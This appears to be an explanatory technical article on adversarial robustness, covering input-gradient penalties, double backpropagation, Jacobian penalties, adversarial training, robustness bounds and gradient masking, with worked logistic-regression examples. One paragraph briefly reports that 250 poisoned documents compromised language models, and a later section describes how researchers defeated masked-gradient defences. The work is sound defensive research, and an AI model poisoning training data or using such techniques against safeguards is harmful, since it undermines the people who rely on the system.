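# Gradient penalties and gradient clipping as defences against small perturbations in neural network training

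## How can a small change upset a neural network?

Gradient penalties and gradient clipping both limit the size of a gradient during neural network training. A gradient penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows with the size of a gradient, usually the gradient with respect to the network's input. Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient with respect to the network's weights at a fixed maximum before each training step. Engineers use both to reduce instability, in which a small change has a disproportionately large effect on a network's outputs or its training. However, the two techniques usually act on different gradients, and one gradient can be large while the other is small.

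### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and a final formula turns these scores into probabilities. The loss is a number that measures how bad the output is for a given example. For classifiers, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

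Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. Each step computes the derivative of the loss on a batch of examples with respect to every weight, then moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The vector of these derivatives is the **parameter gradient**. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule from the loss back through each layer. Continuing past the first layer to the input gives the **input gradient**, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed.

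### Where the change can enter

A small change can reach the inputs of a finished network, its weights, or the data it sees during training.

The best-known example is a small change to the network's input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest alteration to an image that would change a network's classification. For every network and every image they tried, they found an alteration that was barely visible. They called the altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets them wrong. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, tailored distortions averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable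 to people, yet networks still classified about half of them correctly.

Networks can be just as sensitive to changes in their weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in the language model Mistral-7B to zero. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a four-choice science quiz, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. In OLMo-1B, a smaller model, zeroing two weights raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 13 to 47,951. Earlier work had located these weights by the spikes they cause in the network's internal values. Zeroing the two largest weights the team could find in each of five other models had no measurable effect, so a weight's size is a poor guide to how much it matters.

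A change in the training data affects a network indirectly, by changing the weights it learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments with language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, in which 250 malicious documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Training data can also cause harm accidentally. A single unusual batch can produce a very large parameter gradient, and one step using that gradient can move the weights far from useful values.

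### Measuring a change and its effect

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on changes to an image lets every pixel value move at the same time by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

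Suppose an attacker may add to the input x any change δ whose norm is at most ε. If g is the input gradient, calculus gives, for small δ,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The worst case is the δ that makes this sum largest within the limit, and the sum then equals ε times the **dual norm** of g. The dual norm is the measure of gradient size that matches the chosen measure of perturbation size: L1 for an L-infinity limit, L-infinity for an L1 limit, and L2 for L2. In symbols, an attack limited in the Lp norm goes with the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A perturbation of size ε therefore raises the loss by at most about ε times the dual norm of the input gradient.

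Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and explain why random noise does much less harm. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker gives each entry of δ the same sign as the matching entry of g, so every term of the sum is positive, whereas with random signs the terms mostly cancel. The same calculation applies to changes to the weights, with the parameter gradient in place of g.

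Small changes can have a larger effect when the input has many entries. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. Networks can be vulnerable even before training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a convolutional network (the standard design for images) with random weights, one gradient step typically flips the output. The step's length is of the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so the step is about 0.26% of the image's length, times a constant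 that depends on the architecture. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and a smooth nonlinearity, so it doesn't cover the popular ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero.

### A worked example

Logistic regression is a single-layer network small enough to check by hand. It computes a score s = w·x and turns it into p = 1/(1 + e^−s), the probability that the label y is 1. If w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.5) and y = 1, the score is 3 − 2 = 1 and p = 0.731. The model is right with moderate confidence, and the loss is 0.313.

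Both gradients contain the same error term, p − y = −0.269. The input gradient is (p − y)w = (−0.81, 1.08), with an L2 length of 1.34. The parameter gradient is (p − y)x = (−0.27, −0.13), with a length of 0.30. Clipping the parameter gradient at a threshold of 1 changes nothing here because its length is below 1, even though the loss is quite sensitive to the input. The table gives the most damaging change of size 0.1 under each norm.

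| Norm that limits the change to 0.1 | Worst change to x | Dual norm of the input gradient | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.1, +0.1) | 1.88 | 0.188 | 0.241 |
| L2 | (−0.06, +0.08) | 1.34 | 0.134 | 0.161 |
| L1 | (0, +0.1) | 1.08 | 0.108 | 0.124 |

The loss always rises by more than the first-order estimate here, because it curves upward as the score falls. The estimate is exact only for infinitesimal changes. For finite changes, the terms it omits can in principle be larger than the first-order term, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments. An L-infinity change of 0.15 is enough to push the score below zero and flip the decision.

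The input gradient scales with the weights and the parameter gradient scales with the inputs, so the two can move in opposite directions. For example, measuring the same inputs in units a hundred times smaller changes x to (100, 50), and shrinking w to (0.03, −0.04) keeps the predictions the same. The input gradient now has length 0.013 and the parameter gradient has length 30, which clipping at 1 would reduce by a factor of 30.

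### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

While the input gradient describes only the loss, the **Jacobian** is the matrix of derivatives of all the network's outputs with respect to all its inputs. To first order, a change δ in the input shifts the outputs by the Jacobian times δ. In the example, with the score as the output, the Jacobian is w, and multiplying it by the error term p − y gives the input gradient. The usual measure of the Jacobian's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, show that this norm measures average sensitivity, because it determines the expected squared change in the output under small random noise. An attacker who picks the worst direction can change the output more than that average suggests.

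Both quantities are local, since they describe the network at one input. The **Lipschitz constant** is a global measure, defined as the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, apply the idea to the loss, whose Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of its input gradient over all inputs. In the example, that norm is 5|p − y|, which approaches 5 for inputs that the model gets confidently wrong, so the constant is 5, nearly four times the local value of 1.34.

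A deep network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer separately and multiplied the results. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, their bounds for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small enough upper bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

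### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Three attacks recur in the experimental literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step: it adds ε times the sign of the input gradient to the input.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, moves the input back inside the permitted distance if it has strayed outside.
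- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four attacks that need no hand-tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, and two of a different design.

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst L-infinity change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

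Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. It can overstate a network's robustness but not understate it, since a stronger attack might succeed where the chosen one failed. Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. One cause was gradient masking, in which gradients look small or useless to an attacker even though damaging perturbations exist nearby. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard with AutoAttack as the common test.

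Most of the leading entries there use **adversarial training**, which perturbs the training inputs at each step to raise the loss and then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss within the permitted distance of each input. They used PGD to approximate that maximum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network they trained was 46% accurate against their strongest attack at the time.

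*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 RobustBench models for the same dataset, published between 2018 and 2024, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, along with 93.6% on unaltered images. On average, the models scored 7.6 percentage points lower on unaltered images than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

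### Weight decay is a different penalty

Weight decay, or the L2 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. It is easy to confuse with a gradient penalty, and the two can coincide for a linear model. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) point out in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* that a linear model's Jacobian is its weight matrix, so penalising the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm is weight decay. In the worked example, the squared norm and the sum of squared weights are both 3² + 4² = 25.

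Weight decay no longer matches the gradient penalty when the penalty is on the gradient of the loss. The squared input gradient in the example is 1.81, and it falls to 0.36 at x = (2, 1), where the model is more confident. The weight decay penalty is 25 at both points. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly noted that L1 weight decay keeps penalising weights after the model has become confident, whereas the extra loss from adversarial training can disappear. In their digit experiments, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but L1 decay on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and training error stayed above 5%.

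Weight decay and a penalty on the Jacobian differ more when a network has several layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. If a = b = 1, the Jacobian is 1 and the sum of squared weights is 2. If a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, so the Jacobian is still 1, but the sum is 100.01. Weight decay therefore controls sensitivity only indirectly. Hoffman and colleagues measured the difference in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. The average Jacobian norm on test images was 32.9 without any penalty, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with a penalty on the Jacobian, while accuracy on clean images stayed within half a percentage point of 99% in all three cases.

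## How does a penalty on input gradients work?

An input-gradient penalty changes what training minimises. For an example with loss ℓ(x) and input gradient g, the objective becomes the average over the training data of

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)·‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖ is a norm of g and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each weight update now tries both to lower the loss at the example and to flatten the loss around it. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. If λ is too large, the network does best by ignoring its input, since a constant output has an input gradient of zero.

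Penalties on input gradients are much older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added one to help networks do better on unseen data. They reasoned that a small change to an input should not change the output.

### Choosing the norm

The norm in the penalty should be the dual of the norm that limits the attack, because ε times the dual norm of the gradient is the first-order estimate of the damage. An L2 penalty therefore suits attacks limited in L2, and an L1 penalty suits attacks limited in L-infinity. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. A gradient with an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it is concentrated on one of these values, and about 55 if it is spread evenly over all of them. An L2 penalty is the same for both gradients, although an L-infinity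 attacker could do about 55 times as much damage with the second.

The choice of norm seems to matter less on real networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each penalty and found almost identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability after adjusting λ for the different scales of the two norms. The average L1 and L2 norms were nearly proportional across all their networks, which would follow if the gradient's entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size.

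Whether to square the norm depends on how one models the attacker. An attacker with a hard limit ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖, which leads to a penalty on the norm itself. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared version from an attacker who may make a change of any size r but has r²/(2δ) subtracted from the gain, where δ is a constant. To first order, the attacker's net gain is r‖g‖ − r²/(2δ). It is largest at r = δ‖g‖, where it equals (δ/2)‖g‖², so λ = δ. If the loss also curves upward, with curvature of at most C, the same calculation gives an upper bound with λ = δ/(1 − δC), as long as δC is below 1. Unlike the unsquared penalty, the squared penalty has a weaker effect on training as the gradient shrinks, so it acts mostly on examples where the loss is steep.

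### Double backpropagation

To train on this objective, one needs the derivative of ‖g‖² with respect to the weights. Since g is already a derivative, this means differentiating twice:

1. Run the network forward on x and compute the loss, storing the intermediate values.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the input to get g, and record every operation in this pass.
3. Compute the penalty (λ/2)‖g‖² and add it to the loss.
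4. Backpropagate from this total to the weights, going back through the recorded operations of step 2 as well as those of step 1.
5. Update the weights as usual.

Step 4 has to cover both passes because g depends on the weights in two ways. Each layer multiplies the backward signal by its weights, and the weights also determine the forward-pass values at which the derivatives are evaluated. The derivative of ½‖g‖² with respect to the weights is a matrix of mixed second derivatives (one for each pair of a weight and an input) multiplied by g. For a large network that matrix would be too big to store, but backpropagation computes the product without forming it.

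The logistic regression example from the previous section is small enough to do by hand. With w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.5) and y = 1, the input gradient is (p − y)w. The derivative of half its squared L2 length with respect to w is

(p − y)·p(1 − p)·‖w‖²·x + (p − y)²·w = (−1.322, −0.661) + (0.217, −0.289) ≈ (−1.10, −0.95).

Gradient descent subtracts this vector from w. Subtracting the term in w shrinks the weights, as weight decay would. Subtracting the term in x, which is about four times as long here, raises the score of the correct class, so the model becomes more confident and the error p − y shrinks. A step of 0.1 times this gradient lowers the squared input gradient by 21%, from 1.81 to 1.42, but shortens w by only 0.2%, so the penalty on the loss gradient falls while the score remains almost as sensitive to the input as before.

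ReLU networks cause a further difficulty, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains algebraically. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so the derivative of the slope is zero almost everywhere, and the second differentiation gives no signal about which ReLUs should switch on or off. A penalty on the gradient of the network's score therefore sends no gradient to the biases (the constants that each layer adds), even though they help determine which ReLUs are on. A penalty on the gradient of the loss does send the biases a signal, but only through the error term at the output.

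This may be one reason early results with the method were mixed. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained the same image classifier with ReLUs and with GELUs, a smooth alternative. At the penalty strength they needed, the GELU version trained well but the ReLU version failed to train properly. Training could also collapse unless they used a low initial learning rate and an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight, because the gradient norm changes drastically in the early steps.

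### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation by measuring the slope of the loss directly. An ordinary backward pass gives g, and dividing g by its L2 length gives the steepest direction d. They then treat d as a constant, move the input a short distance h along it, and replace ‖g‖² with

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)².

Differentiating this expression with respect to the weights requires only two ordinary parameter gradients, one at x and one at x + hd. Treating d as a constant introduces no first-order error, because d is the steepest direction and rotating it slightly would not change the slope to first order.

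In the logistic regression example, the exact value of ‖g‖² is 1.81. The approximation gives 1.88 with h = 0.01, the step Finlay and Oberman used, and 2.59 with h = 0.1. Both are too high because the loss curves upward along d. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful, since minimising the approximation also discourages curvature, which an exact gradient penalty would not penalise.

The L1 version sets d to the signs of g, divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. The measured slope is then ‖g‖₁/√N, so the penalty is the squared L1 norm divided by N. For CIFAR-10 images, λ = 1 here is equivalent to a weight of about 0.0003 on the undivided squared L1 norm, so the published λ values for L1 and L2 penalties are not comparable. Finite differences were faster than double backpropagation, by roughly 10% on networks sized for handwritten digits and 50% on CIFAR-10 networks.

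### Penalties on the whole Jacobian

A penalty on the Jacobian acts on the outputs themselves, so a network cannot reduce it just by becoming more confident. It also needs no labels. However, the Jacobian is difficult to compute because it has one row for every output, and a backward pass gives only one row, or one weighted sum of rows, at a time.

The number of passes needed to compute the squared Frobenius norm exactly grows with the number of classes. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) gives an optimised algorithm for a closely related penalty, which sums the squared gradients of all C class outputs in a ReLU network with L layers. It needs 2CL + 2L − 1 linear operations, compared with 3CL + L − C for a naive implementation. For a 50-layer network and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, that is about 100,000 operations instead of 149,000.

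Hoffman and colleagues replaced the exact sum with a random estimate. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with C entries, one per output, and backpropagate the dot product of v and the outputs to the input. The result is vJ, where J is the Jacobian. Because v is equally likely to point in any direction, the average of ‖vJ‖² is the squared Frobenius norm divided by C, so multiplying ‖vJ‖² by C gives an estimate that is correct on average. For example, if a network with two inputs and two outputs has a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), the squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 1 = 10, and the average of ‖vJ‖² is 5, which doubles to 10. One random vector per example gives a noisy estimate, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. With batches of 100 handwritten digits, training with one vector per example gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

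The Frobenius norm measures only average sensitivity. For changes measured in L2, the worst-case sensitivity is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch an input change. It is 3 in the two-output example. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, estimate the spectral norm by power iteration. They start with a random input direction, multiply it by the Jacobian to get the change in the outputs, multiply that change by the transposed Jacobian to get a new input direction, and repeat. Each round amplifies the most-stretched direction relative to the others. They then penalise the squared spectral norm at each training example.

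An older method instead penalises the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which limits an upper bound on the network's sensitivity across all inputs. In experiments by Roth and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this method barely changed the Jacobian's stretching factors at test images, while the penalty at the training examples reduced them considerably. A global bound can depend mostly on regions that contain no data. A robust classifier needs to be highly sensitive in some of these regions, because its output has to change sharply somewhere between the classes.

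*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) penalises the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian, which is the length of its longest row. The paper writes the Jacobian with one row per input value, so the norm measures the effect of the input value that changes the class scores most. To first order, this is the largest L2 change in the scores that an attack can cause per unit of L1 change to the input.

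Power iteration is unreliable for this norm. On a two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it converges to the wrong value, 1, at least 29.5% of the time. Tsyganov and colleagues instead use random vectors of +1s and −1s to estimate the squared length of every row at once, then compute the exact length of the row with the largest estimate. Their penalty gave better results than the Frobenius and spectral penalties in tests on two image datasets, though the strongest attack tested had only two steps.

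### Layer-wise penalties

Two 2026 proposals avoid double backpropagation by penalising derivatives inside the network. Each layer's derivatives have a known formula, so the penalty can be computed during the forward pass and then differentiated once, like any other part of the loss.

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) penalises the squared Frobenius norm of each layer's own Jacobian, averaged over the layers. For each layer, it calculates this by multiplying each neuron's squared slope by the sum of its squared incoming weights, then adding up the results. With ReLUs, whose slope is 0 or 1, the penalty amounts to weight decay on the active neurons.

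Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, describe ChainzRule, a network with learnable polynomials in place of ReLUs. Its forward pass computes each layer's output and the Jacobian of that output with respect to the original input. The penalty is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of these Jacobians. Each Jacobian has one column for every input value, and each layer has to multiply all the columns, so the extra computation grows with the size of the input. Martnishn and Anderson write that the method takes asymptotically the same computation as a normal forward pass, but elsewhere they give the figure as d forward passes, which fits an exact calculation with d input values (784 for a 28-by-28 image).

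Both penalties measure amplification inside the network as well as sensitivity to the input. In the earlier example, the network multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a = b = 1, both sums are 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the DREG sum is 100.01 and the ChainzRule sum is 101. The case for penalising this internal amplification therefore rests on experiments. Martnishn trained small fully connected networks 960 times, using four activation functions, six regularisation methods and eight datasets. DREG averaged 76.70% accuracy, compared with 76.36% for an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% for no regularisation. Half the datasets were noisy, but none of the tests involved adversarial attacks.

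### Training with random noise

Adding random noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as a squared L2 penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved this for small noise. Take a network with a single output f(x), a target t and the squared error ½(f(x) − t)². Add independent noise with mean zero and variance η² to each input value, expand f to second order, and average over the noise. The terms that are linear in the noise vanish, which leaves

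½(f − t)² + ½η²‖∇f‖² + ½η²(f − t)·(sum of the second derivatives of f).

The middle term is a gradient penalty with λ = η². The last term has no lower bound, so minimising it directly would be unsafe. Bishop's main result is that this term vanishes at the minimum, where f(x) is almost exactly the average target for inputs like x, so f − t averages to about zero. The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach that average, and it doesn't cover how training reaches the minimum.

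Bishop's penalty uses the derivative of the output, whereas the objective at the start of this section uses the derivative of the loss. For a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss, his penalty becomes ½η²·p(1 − p)·‖∇s‖², where s is the score and p is the predicted probability that y = 1. The squared norm of the loss gradient is (p − y)²‖∇s‖². If the model's probabilities are accurate, so that y is 1 a fraction p of the time, (p − y)² averages p(1 − p). Training with noise then matches the squared L2 penalty on average, though not for each example.

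Random noise raises the loss much less than a worst-case change does. In the logistic regression example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input raises the average loss by about 0.025. The worst change with an L2 norm of 0.1 raises it by 0.161, even though the noise vector is typically longer than 0.1.

### Adversarial training to first order

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst change, so the linear term no longer averages out. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues considered a version that gives equal weight to each clean example and its attacked copy. The attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖, with the dual norm, so

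½·(ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + δ)) ≈ ½·(ℓ(x) + ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖) = ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖.

To first order, training on FGSM examples is the same as adding an L1 penalty on the input gradient. The norm is not squared because the attacker has a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the approximation by training CIFAR-10 networks both ways at many strengths. The two methods produced nearly the same curves for gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability.

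This link is a reason to scale the penalty by the size of the attack, ε. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimise 0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. They divide pixel values by σ before feeding them to the network, so ε/σ is the size of the attack in the network's input units.

Roth and colleagues proved that, under narrower conditions, multi-step adversarial training is exactly equivalent to penalising an operator norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest change in the scores per unit of input change. The network must use ReLUs or similar piecewise linear functions, and ε must be so small that no permitted change switches any ReLU on or off. The attacker must maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed scores instead of the cross-entropy, and must take steps so large that each one depends only on the current gradient. If input and score changes are both measured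 in L2, the operator norm is the spectral norm.

Training helps a network approximately satisfy the condition on ε, even though the condition looks severe. Adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear throughout the range of perturbations used in training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with the spectral penalty were about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

Roth and colleagues conclude that an input-gradient penalty is a weaker defence than multi-step adversarial training, because the input gradient corresponds to a single round of power iteration. In the two-output example, if the loss gradient weights the two scores by −1 and 1, the input gradient is (−3, 1), which is 18° from the most-stretched direction. A second round of power iteration gives (−27, 1), which is 2° from it.

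Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that seven-step PGD training had about the same trade-off as the simple gradient penalties. The size of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common 8/255 limit. For very small changes, the input gradient is by definition the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Larger changes shift the class probabilities along the way, which gives an advantage to an attack that recomputes its direction at each step.

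### Computing cost

Double backpropagation is slower than ordinary training but faster than multi-step adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed all three on eight V100 graphics processors with Swin-B, an image transformer. Ordinary training takes 2 network passes per batch, one forward and one backward, and took 0.75 seconds. The L1 gradient penalty takes 5 passes and took 1.85 seconds. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes 8 passes, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, and took 2.94 seconds.

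The table compares these timings with those from other experiments. The ratios depend on the network and hardware, so only ratios from the same source and dataset are directly comparable.

| Source | Dataset | Method | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Jacobian penalty, one random vector | 1.3 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Jacobian penalty, one random vector | about 2 |
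| Finlay and Oberman | ImageNet | L2 penalty, finite differences | 1.6–1.7 |
| Finlay and Oberman | CIFAR-10 | L1 penalty, finite differences | 2.5 |
| Finlay and Oberman | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, seven steps | 5.3–5.9 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ImageNet | L1 penalty, double backpropagation | 2.5 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | ImageNet | Adversarial training, three steps | 3.9 |

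Some penalties need as much computation as adversarial training, or more. Roth and colleagues' spectral penalty needs as much as PGD training, since each round of power iteration takes a forward and a backward pass, as an attack step does. By the count above, one-step adversarial training would need only 4 passes, one fewer than the gradient penalty. Tsyganov and colleagues applied their Jacobian penalty only once every few training steps, which added almost nothing to the training time and still gave better results than the other penalties they tested.

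## What does a small input gradient guarantee?

A small input gradient guarantees only that very small changes to the input have little effect on the loss. To rule out mistakes from a change of a particular size, we also need to know how far the loss is from the level at which the network starts to make mistakes, and how much the gradient can grow nearby. Finlay and Oberman combine these quantities in two lower bounds on the size of the smallest change that causes a mistake.

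### Two lower bounds

Let ℓ0 be a loss value below which the network is always correct. For cross-entropy, log 2 ≈ 0.693 works, because a lower loss means the correct class has a probability above one half. The loss gap at x is ℓ0 − ℓ(x). A change v can cause a mistake only if it raises the loss by at least this much.

The **L-bound** uses L, the Lipschitz constant of the loss. By definition, v cannot raise the loss by more than L‖v‖. If the network gets x + v wrong, then

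ℓ0 ≤ ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + L‖v‖, and therefore ‖v‖ ≥ (ℓ0 − ℓ(x))/L.

This bound can be very pessimistic, because L may come from a steep region far from x. The **ω-bound** uses the input gradient g at x instead, with an allowance for the error of the linear approximation. Define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate, over all inputs and all changes of size ε or less. For any such change,

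ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + g·v + ω(ε) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖ + ω(ε),

where ‖g‖ is the dual norm. If the right-hand side is below ℓ0, no change of size ε or less can cause a mistake.

A network is therefore robust at x if the loss gap is large, the gradient is small and the approximation error is small. Ordinary training widens the gap by lowering the loss, and the penalty shrinks the gradient, but neither directly reduces the approximation error.

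In the logistic regression example, with w = (3, −4) and x = (1, 0.5), the loss gap is 0.693 − 0.313 = 0.380 and L is 5, so the L-bound is 0.380/5 = 0.076. The curvature of this loss is at most ‖w‖²/4 = 6.25, so ω(ε) is at most 3.125ε², and the ω-bound rules out mistakes up to ε = 0.195. The true distance to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is 1/5 = 0.2. Leaving out ω gives 0.380/1.34 = 0.28, which is not a valid bound because a change of just over 0.2 can flip the decision.

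### A smaller gradient with the same decisions

Multiplying both weights by 10 changes none of the model's decisions, because every score keeps its sign. But the score at x rises from 1 to 10, which brings the predicted probability p very close to the label y. The error term p − y shrinks by a much larger factor than the weights grow, so the input gradient falls from 1.34 to 0.0023. Dividing the original weights by 10 also reduces the gradient, to 0.24, but because the weights are smaller. The decision boundary is 0.2 from x in all three cases.

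| | w = (0.3, −0.4) | w = (3, −4) | w = (30, −40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at x | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Loss gap | 0.049 | 0.380 | 0.693 |
| Input gradient (L2) | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.0023 |
| Lipschitz constant of the loss | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Loss gap divided by gradient (not a valid bound) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 305 |
| L-bound | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| ω-bound | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.047 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

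If we used only the loss gap and gradient, we would estimate that the model with the largest weights could withstand a change of length 305, about 1,500 times the true distance. Both valid bounds get smaller for this model because its loss is flat at x but very steep near the boundary, which increases L and ω.

Part of the problem is that cross-entropy depends on the model's confidence. Finlay and Oberman derive their bounds with a different loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, for which ℓ0 = 0. In the example, this loss is the negative of the score. The L-bound is then 1/5 = 0.2 for the original weights and 10/50 = 0.2 for the larger ones, both exactly right. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the bound because it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

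### Gradient masking

A very small gradient can make an attack fail without making the model more robust. FGSM still works on the model with weights of (30, −40), at least in exact arithmetic, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. But if the weights are 20 times their original size, p is 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM does not change the input.

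This is a simple case of gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation has a similar effect. It divides the network's scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The network trains at a high temperature and learns large scores to compensate. At test time the temperature returns to 1, so the large scores produce probabilities very close to 0 or 1, as in the model with the largest weights. Finlay and Oberman explain that changing the temperature cannot help because the L-bound goes to zero in both directions. Lowering the temperature towards zero sends L to infinity. Raising it shrinks the gradients but also pushes the probabilities towards 1/N for each of N classes, which closes the loss gap.

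Masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 whose inventors claimed robustness even against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Some of these included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

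The team found a way around each obstacle. When a step had no derivative, they ran the real step forwards and used a smooth approximation in the backward pass. They averaged the gradient over many random draws to attack random defences, and for very long computations they rewrote the input in terms of other variables that gave usable gradients. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, and reduced the accuracy of four to 0%. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

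Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

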